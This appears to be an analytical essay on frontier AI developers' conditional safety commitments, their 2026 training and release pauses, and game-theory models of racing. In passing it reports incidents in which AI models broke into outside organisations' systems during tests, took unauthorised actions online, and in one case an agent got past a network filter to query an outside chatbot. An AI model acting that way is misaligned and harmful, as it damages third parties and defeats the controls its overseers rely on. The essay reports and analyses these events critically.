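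The promise to delay while in the lead is also limited, because rivals catch up during the delay. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and regards a lead of more than one month as significant. If its rivals keep their pace, it has promised at most three months of delay, even if the safety problem takes a year to solve. Anthropic does not define "significant", so outsiders cannot work out how long a delay it has promised.

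Anthropic's policy requires it to publish its reasoning if it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds only a small share of that risk. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about its small share plays a major role, the decision needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors, as well as approval from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

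Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In version 3.2, it let the Trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4, effective 8 July, revised the threshold for automated research, which changed when the promises to delay apply. Under the new version, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic argues that AI's contribution might then just be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, with no reason to expect runaway acceleration. The changelog records no substantive change to the three commitments themselves.

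### OpenAI's Charter and its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made a more dramatic promise in its 2018 Charter. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

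This conditional promise asks for more than a slowdown, because OpenAI would have to stop competing and help a rival. It applies only if OpenAI judges that the rival is both ahead and safety-conscious. If OpenAI accepted Amodei's Davos forecast of one or two years, that would roughly meet the Charter's suggested timing. OpenAI could still say that it was just as close to AGI, or that Anthropic was not careful enough. Two leading developers could therefore both sign the Charter and keep racing, each convinced that the other should stop.

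OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses careless rivals. The April 2025 version has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches "Critical". The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed.

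The competitor clause allows an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It set four limits on doing so:

- It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
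- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day or so of its publication. The clause permits OpenAI to continue but does not require it to. It is also narrower than it first looks, because OpenAI cannot act on a mere rumour about a rival or relax its requirements in secret.

The requirements it would relax may already be vague, though. A critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. That gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI was facing models at the Critical level for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework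 while it tightened its controls. Rivals should check whether any new version extends the permission to safeguards during development. A rival's *release* triggers the 2025 clause, so a rival's reckless internal use of a model, which matters most for recursive self-improvement, would not obviously count.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind took a position close to Anthropic's present one a year before Anthropic did. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework said that some safeguards do much less for society if only one developer adopts them. It presented these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that DeepMind's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. It attached nothing like OpenAI's four limits to that warning. Like Hassabis' remarks about a pause that everyone joined, the policy ties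 DeepMind's actions to those of other developers, but it only lets DeepMind do less if they do less and does not commit it to stop if they stop.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also of February 2025, looks stricter. Meta committed to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. However, a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a listed catastrophic scenario. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's model arguably enables nothing unique. On that reading, a rival's careless release could let Meta continue developing a model it would otherwise have had to stop developing, without announcing that it had relaxed its policy.

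xAI relied more on test scores in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. One of its conditions for deployment was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted requests. A fixed score like this doesn't move when a rival releases something dangerous, which makes it harder to erode than a comparison with the rest of the industry. It also gives xAI no reason to be more careful when its rivals are.

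### How one release could lower everyone's standards

Suppose xAI released a weakly safeguarded model that could help make biological weapons. OpenAI could confirm this, announce an adjustment and lower its own safeguards to just above xAI's. DeepMind could decide that some of its measures no longer achieved much. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if *all* the competitors with highly capable models are careful, so if xAI's model were that capable, its weak safeguards alone could stop the promise from applying. None of these companies would have to relax its safeguards, but each could do so without breaking its policy. The next company could then point to several careless releases instead of one.

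OpenAI's rule is that its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. If every developer adopted this rule, the least careful one could not weaken its safeguards further, because it would have no worse rival to cite, and the others could weaken theirs only to just above that level. This would limit the damage, but the least careful developer would still roughly determine how far the others could go. Anthropic has no such limit when a rival is close and careless.

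The limit on adding to overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because each developer measures its own addition against a total that already includes everyone else's. If five developers relax their policies in turn, and each regards an increase of just under 10 per cent as too small to be meaningful, every increase passes the test, but together they raise the total by about 60 per cent. A rule that counted all the relaxations since the first careless release would prevent this, but OpenAI's four limits don't include one.

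Anthropic says that an analysis of marginal risk, the risk its own models add, keeps in mind the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If OpenAI and Anthropic each treat the other's models as unavoidable, each can conclude that it adds little risk by continuing. Yet the two could avoid most of that risk if they stopped together. Anthropic must report its efforts to engage with other developers, but it does not have to offer to stop with them before it goes ahead.

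Developers can also raise one another's standards. Anthropic promises to match a better safeguard at similar cost, so a rival can improve Anthropic's practice by inventing one. But the promise requires only "a significant effort", and Anthropic need not delay anything while it catches up. OpenAI's four limits likewise do not require it to restore its old safeguards if the careless rival becomes more careful.

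The table sorts the clauses by what the developer would do. Developers promised to stop when they are ahead or their rivals are careful, but allowed themselves to continue when rivals are careless.

| Policy | When the clause applies | What the developer does | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter of 2018 | A safety-conscious project is close to AGI first | Stops competing and assists it | Promise to stop |
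| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | Its safeguards are not ready | Pauses, unless it invokes the exception for reckless rivals | Promise to stop, with an exception |
| Anthropic since February 2026 | It has a significant lead | Delays until the risk is contained or the lead is gone | Promise to stop |
| Anthropic since February 2026 | All close competitors are careful | Delays until it matches them | Promise to stop |
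| Anthropic since February 2026 | A close competitor is careless | Considers pausing; may continue, with extra approval if it relies on its small share of the risk | Permission to continue |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own, within four limits | Permission to continue |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others do not adopt similar measures | May not adopt some measures | Permission to continue |
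| Meta, 2025 | A rival's model already gives the same dangerous help | Arguably need not stop | Permission to continue, in effect |

### Who decides that a condition holds?

In every case the developer itself decides whether its condition holds, so it matters a great deal what it does when it is unsure. OpenAI must have rigorous confirmation before it may relax its safeguards, and keeps them in place if it can't tell how careful a rival is. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, so when it can't tell, it has not promised to delay. It admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to know which situation it is in. Better information about rivals would therefore tend to make Anthropic's promises bind more often, but it could also make it easier for OpenAI to relax its safeguards.

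Even a company judging itself can find it hard to tell whether it has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. One way to meet it is for progress to double, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they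 had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this. As Zinner points out, both can be true, because one judgement concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic's promises to delay depend on whether it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and in the filing it did not identify the future models or say when they would arrive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development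 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a 5 November promise by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish to report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy.

Even if such a model is imminent, Anthropic probably does not have to delay it because of its lead. It would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, and Amodei says the American developers are only a few months apart. Whether the promise to match careful competitors applies depends on what Anthropic knows about OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's private safeguards.

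Anthropic's recent slowdown measures go beyond these written commitments. In November, Amodei called them first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when the work behind its six-week delay is finished and which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait.

A developer can also relax a safeguard without a competitor clause by changing its policy. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect against model theft by some employees, arguing that so few people could do this that the overall risk barely changed. Anthropic's chief executive and policy officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has promised to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a rival that had slowed down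 in reliance on one of its safety commitments might not learn that the commitment had been dropped until that day.

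## What have developers slowed or held back on their own?

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit, although nothing in its rewritten policy clearly required it to. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports Amodei saying that the company first had models of this class in February and did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported that Anthropic announced Mythos in April and gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google. The partners could then repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that its developer at first kept from the public entirely.

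In October, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had accused the company of racing. Some of the decisions, such as turning away firms under Chinese control, reduced Anthropic's sales without slowing its AI work. He wrote of Mythos, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

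He is probably right that Anthropic lost ground, but it gave up at most four months for safety, because every developer spends some time testing a model before release and Anthropic would have tested a harmless one too. A developer that keeps a model from customers also loses revenue and attention, but it can still use the model in its own research. Big Technology asked whether Anthropic was talking about danger to hide a shortage of computing power to serve the model to the public. Mowshowitz believed Anthropic about the danger because it had publicly demonstrated many of the flaws and the largest technology firms were cooperating. That is good evidence that Mythos was dangerous, but Anthropic could also have been short of computing power.

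A Chinese model, GLM-5.3, gives a rough idea of how much of Anthropic's lead the four-month delay took up. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If Anthropic was comparing it with the model it had in February, Chinese developers needed about eight months to catch up on this one skill, and Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for four of those months.

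### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three such incidents, which it found by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A mistake in setting up an outside firm's test environment had given the models internet access. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which the model had internet access by design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

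CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported that Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly stopped its internal ones. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Stopping an evaluation doesn't in itself slow capability improvements, though it may delay a release that depends on the results.

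The other half of Anthropic's response affected reinforcement learning, the training in which a model practises tasks in simulated environments and is rewarded for success. Anthropic shut down its riskiest environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual check or a better automatic monitor, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). Mills and Sabin (2026) recalled in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails.

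OpenAI paused before Anthropic. On 18 August it said that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Nolan (2026) describes both companies' pauses in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Each company had its own break-ins to deal with and would have had reason to pause even if the other had carried on, so the pauses may not be an example of the matching that supporters of a joint slowdown hope for.

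OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. KTVU reports that on 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company had planned to release the model in October, so it was holding back a nearly finished product as well as pausing training.

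A smaller example is Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Zuckerberg cited it in September to support his argument that each lab can hold back by itself. But Meta had disclosed on 5 August that a Muse model had broken into another company during a test, so the delay may have been a response to the break-in.

### The delay to Anthropic's next model

The steps Amodei announced on 30 November affect different models at different stages, and some headlines conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six-week delay as a delay to a model's release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation from November to January. The six-week delay applies to that next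 generation, which does not exist yet. Separately, Anthropic is holding back models it has already trained.

Anthropic is using the delay mainly to make its next model harder to steal and better behaved. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is improving the data and environments it trains them on. Before it includes important new algorithms in training, it is also checking whether they are safe and whether people can monitor the models that use them. Amodei says Anthropic has repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. If he is not satisfied with progress by January, the delay will continue.

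Staff transfers may slow Anthropic for longer than the delay will. In recent months it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train its models and make them run efficiently. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first group will stay in its new work indefinitely. A training run can start in January and make up lost time, but a team that has lost its most experienced people will work more slowly until it replaces them. Some of the transferred staff's new work, such as better monitoring, may also help Anthropic train capable models, so the loss is hard to estimate.

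WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei judged the six weeks against the leads at stake. He says these are rarely more than a few months between American frontier companies and rarely more than six to 12 months over Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is 46 per cent of a three-month lead over an American rival. It is 23 per cent of a six-month lead over Chinese developers and 12 per cent of a 12-month one. Since he says leads are rarely longer than this, the typical lead is shorter and six weeks would use up more of it.

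These percentages are based on the assumptions that Anthropic has a lead and that it makes no progress during the delay, when in fact its smaller-scale research continues. They do support Amodei on one point, because the delay uses up a much larger share of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google than of its lead over China. A developer that delayed by six weeks would still have most of its lead over Chinese developers, so competition with China is a weak reason for refusing a delay of this size.

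Outsiders can confirm little of this. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The best evidence is Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, which already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk. The evaluators now working inside the company could in principle check the rest.

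The cost is equally hard to see from outside. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, but Tech Trenches points out that a major index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it. The rise therefore may not mean that investors saw no cost. Anthropic can also use the computing power it had set aside for pretraining in other ways in the meantime, such as serving customers, so it does not lose the full value of six weeks.

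### The hold on releases and internal use

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so the pause either began after that or covers only models more capable than those two. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also noted that the company had kept releasing new models in recent months. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic launches another frontier model, but not whether it has one ready.

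Johnson also quotes a passage that received less attention, in which Amodei says Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. If the main danger is recursive self-improvement, this matters more than delaying a public launch, because a developer's own staff would use the model to build its successor. Amodei does not name the model or give dates, so outsiders are less able to judge this step than any of Anthropic's others.

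### Fourteen days against 60 to 90

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies directly to internal use. It starts each time the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and it exempts safety and security work. The 60- to 90-day period that Amodei wants the law to require would have the same exemption.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which is 16 to 23 per cent of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants everyone to observe. It is waiting for a law before adding the other 46 to 76 days. Amodei says the period may grow, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports, but he has set no schedule for that.

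The gap narrows somewhat because Anthropic's own rule applies to each model that advances the frontier, while the proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. If only one in three of the models that triggered Anthropic's rule counted as significantly better, its own rule would impose 42 days of waiting for every 60 to 90 days under the law. But a developer normally tests a new model before its staff may use it. If that testing takes a week, the rule adds only one week to what Anthropic would have done anyway.

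The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the rule might add only 84 days of delay. He assumes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, with a 14-day wait for each. Six waits under the proposed law would total 360 to 540 days.

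Häggström says his calculation is generous to Anthropic because it assumes no progress during the waits. In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make their work 10 per cent faster, they would lose 1.4 days' worth of work in a 14-day wait, and a little over eight days, rather than 84, in six such waits. They would lose nine days in each 90-day wait. At today's levels of automation, even the legal version might slow a developer less than its length suggests.

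But the wait delays research more as AI does more of the work. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would lose 14 days of work at the old speed. If models could build their successors alone within a few days, the wait would limit each line of models to at most 26 generations a year under Anthropic's rule, and four to six under the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from running away. The comparison is fair for a wait of 60 to 90 days, but hardly for Anthropic's, which would give people only two weeks to understand each model before it began work on the next.

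People outside Anthropic currently have no published way to check even the 14 days. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei does not say in his essay who will log which research used the new model, or whether anyone will publish the log.

### What prompted each step

The table gives the apparent cause of each step, what the developer gave up by taking it, and who could confirm it. The cause matters because a pause that follows an accident or a policy is weak evidence of how willing a developer is to slow down.

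| When, in 2026 | What the developer held back | Cause | Cost | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos, about four months | Neither incident nor clear policy duty | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | The public for April and June; Anthropic for February |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and risky training environments, several weeks | Incident | Some training time; 150 engineers moved | Anthropic, with a METR review planned |
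| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Incident, and perhaps policy | Training time | OpenAI |
| By September | Meta: launch of a Muse model | Perhaps an incident | Later sales | Meta |
| September | OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models, until safeguards improve | Incident | Training and research time | OpenAI |
| 28 September | OpenAI: planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns, and perhaps policy | Sales of a nearly finished model | The public, for the missing release |
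| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next models, at least six weeks | Neither | Up to about half of a three-month lead | Anthropic, and partly its prospectus |
| November | Anthropic: new frontier releases, until classifiers improve | Neither incident nor clear policy duty | Some later launches | The public for releases; Anthropic for finished models |
| From November | Anthropic: use of new models in capabilities research, 14 days each | Neither | Small now, larger as AI does more research | Anthropic |

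No developer in this record clearly slowed down solely because a written policy required it. OpenAI comes closest. The rules for Critical models in its Preparedness Framework were a reason to hold back work on Astra in August even without the Hugging Face incident, and the framework's release conditions may have ruled out GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI had other reasons to stop in both cases.

Only Anthropic has taken steps that had neither cause. Its pretraining delay, which Amodei says no incident prompted, is the best evidence in the record that a developer will slow its training when nothing forces it to. This evidence is imperfect because Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations that summer, and any sensible company would have reviewed its security afterwards. Amodei's denial rules out a particular incident as the trigger, but the summer's events as a whole probably still influenced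 the decision.

The steps also differ in whether they slow the improvement of AI. The longest, a four-month delay for Mythos, held back public access to a model that Anthropic already had. None of the steps that affected training or research has a stated length of more than about six weeks, although OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's pretraining delay had no fixed end.

### What carried on

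Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first pacing essay. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, for a total of three frontier releases in the eleven weeks between his two essays. He had said pacing would not mean halting progress, so the releases don't contradict him. They also provide little evidence about the pretraining delay, which can only affect products that would have arrived months later.

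Google has gone faster. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on one index of coding agents. On 18 September, Google had disclosed that Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired, according to KTVU. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap. Google was therefore presenting the use of new models to build newer ones as an achievement while Anthropic was restricting it. If Neon is as good as Google claims, Anthropic may also have been behind Google, at least in coding, while it was holding back.

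OpenAI's record is more mixed. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's first essay, and then shelved the model's successor. It is the only one of the three companies known to have shelved a planned frontier release in the weeks after its chief executive called for pacing.

Anthropic's spending plans, which show what it expects to do over several years, do not suggest that it is preparing to slow down much. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports Calvin's list of the company's racing behaviour, which includes a $500 billion commitment to buy computing power, a team to design its own chips, and handing 26 per cent of its research and development tasks to Claude. Anthropic also needs computing power to serve customers and do safety research, but none of the November steps involved cancelling an order for it. A developer that delays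 one training run while its supply of chips grows can make the next run larger.

Anthropic is also starting from a much faster pace than a year ago. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 per cent of the speed-up. A developer moving at twice its old pace could stop all progress for six weeks a year and still improve as much in that year as it once did in 21 months.

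## Why would a developer that wants everyone to slow down keep racing?

A developer that would slow down if its rivals did may still race because it doubts they will. How much doubt it takes to make the developer race depends on how much better or worse each outcome is, so working that out requires putting numbers on the outcomes as well as ranking them.

### Two games that differ by one number

In a simple example, a developer and its only rival each value a joint slowdown at 4, racing while the other slows at 3, a joint race at 2 and slowing alone at 0. Each would slow down if the other did, so they are in an assurance game. The table gives the developer's payoffs.

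| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 4 if the rival also slows and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 4p. Racing is worth 3 if the rival slows and 2 if it doesn't, for an average of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Slowing is therefore at least as good as racing only if p is at least 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of slowing expects 2 from slowing and 2.5 from racing, so it races even though it would most like both to slow down.

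The threshold is this high because the developer can lose more by slowing than it can gain. If the rival races, slowing leaves the developer 2 points worse off than racing would. If the rival slows, slowing too is only 1 point better than pulling ahead. Slowing is therefore the better choice only if the rival is more than twice as likely to slow as to race.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from joining the slowdown, however likely the rival is to slow. Even a developer that was certain its rival would slow would get 5 by racing and 4 by joining. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if they slowed. A fine of 2 points for racing while the other slowed would reduce the 5 to 3 and restore the assurance game.

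Whether a developer keeps racing depends largely on how much it thinks it would gain by racing while its rivals held back, and how much it thinks this would add to the danger. Two companies with identical commercial prospects could have different incentives to race because one of them thinks AI is more dangerous.

### Four rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have at least four rivals. Suppose any one rival can spoil a slowdown by racing. A developer with the assurance-game payoffs then needs a 2/3 chance that all four rivals will slow down before it does so itself. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 90 per cent likely to slow down, since 0.9 to the fourth power is about 2/3.

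That is a lot of confidence to have in a competitor. If all five developers wanted a joint slowdown, and each thought every other was 85 per cent likely to join, each would put the chance of all four others joining at 52 per cent. All five would race, even though each sincerely wanted the slowdown and none considered its own choice reckless.

The independence assumption is unrealistic because developers watch one another and react to the same accidents and laws. If all four rivals were sure to make the same choice, a developer would need only 67 per cent confidence in them as a group. A law that bound everyone would have roughly this effect. But connected decisions can also make racing more likely. If OpenAI suspects that Anthropic distrusts Meta, it has a reason to expect Anthropic to race, even if it doesn't doubt Anthropic's intentions.

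The assumption that a single racer ruins the slowdown is also too strong, because a developer that is far behind could race for six weeks without overtaking anyone. But leaving one such company out of the calculation doesn't help much, since the other three must still be about 87 per cent reliable each.

### What would lower the threshold?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, named five factors that make AI companies likelier to cooperate on safety. Four of them correspond to the payoffs in the table, and trust corresponds to p:

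- **High trust:** the developer thinks its rivals are likely to slow.
- **Shared upside:** a joint slowdown is worth more to everyone.
- **Low exposure:** a developer that slows alone loses less.
- **Low advantage:** a developer that races alone gains less.
- **Shared downside:** a joint race is worse for everyone.

In the assurance game, moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in favour of cooperation lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. But with four independent rivals, each would still have to be 84 per cent likely to cooperate. Making cooperation more attractive helps less than one would expect when so many companies have to cooperate at once.

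The case for racing also assumes that being first is worth a lot. Askell and her co-authors made that assumption but noted that it may be false, because companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that holds for AI, a developer gives up less by slowing alone. Askell and her co-authors also treated companies as if they cared only about profit. They chose this as a worst case, not because they believed it, and warned that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. A chief executive who thinks rivals care only about money will expect them to race and will race too, which confirms the rivals' belief that the executive cares only about money.

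### Is it only a problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They conclude that each government would rather hold back if it believed the other would, because the race could start a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or hand extreme power to a few people even in the country that won.

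In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and restraint alone 0. By the same arithmetic as before, a government should hold back if it sees more than a 1/9 chance that the other will too, even if it thinks the other will probably cheat. This is why they say that verification need not be perfect. But the threshold is low because they value winning the race at only 2, and a government that was confident of controlling superintelligence would value it far higher. They give an example of such confidence. If the United States saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if America did not, and thought both outcomes equally terrible, it would build.

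Their argument applies only partly to companies. A system that escaped control would threaten everybody, including the company that built it. But a company does not usually expect to be conquered if it comes second, so it has less to fear from slowing alone than a government does. Its reasons for wanting to win are also more ordinary.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe hurts everyone, whoever causes it, so it "cancels out" when a player compares moving first with waiting, and only the advantage of being first remains. The risk therefore gives players no reason to wait, whereas economists normally expect a company to delay an investment that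 might go badly wrong.

If the rival is going to build the same dangerous system anyway, catastrophe is about as likely whether the developer races or slows, so that risk cancels out of the comparison. If the rival would have slowed down, a developer that races alone creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, and the risk does not cancel. A developer's estimate of p therefore affects its decision twice, through the risk of being left behind and through how far it feels responsible for the danger. The replacement argument, that a careful developer who stops only hands the lead to someone worse, depends on the same low estimate of p.

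A developer holds back more reliably when it alone bears the danger. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares language models with human players, uses a race game that lasts nine rounds on average. A company moves forward 1 step per round if it develops safely and 1.5 if it develops unsafely. Unsafe development always earns more within the round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that this company, and no other, loses everything it has earned. The company therefore has a reason to be careful even if its rival has none. The pauses after last summer's break-ins were responses to this kind of danger, since a break-in harms the reputation of the company whose agents did it. The risk of a shared catastrophe gives each company a weaker reason to hold back, because most of the harm would fall on others.

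### How racing erodes precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

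Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when enmity is 1 and maximum capability is 2. At these values, a team can make up half of the largest possible gap in capability by dropping every precaution.

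| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is generally more likely when more teams compete. A team that cuts precautions raises the risk of disaster only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more competitors. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting precautions helps a team win just as much against four rivals as against one, so teams cut more when there are more rivals. Safety then equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. If five such teams face a 60 per cent chance of disaster, halving their enmity cuts it to 20 per cent.

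Extra teams make the race safer in just one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with many teams.

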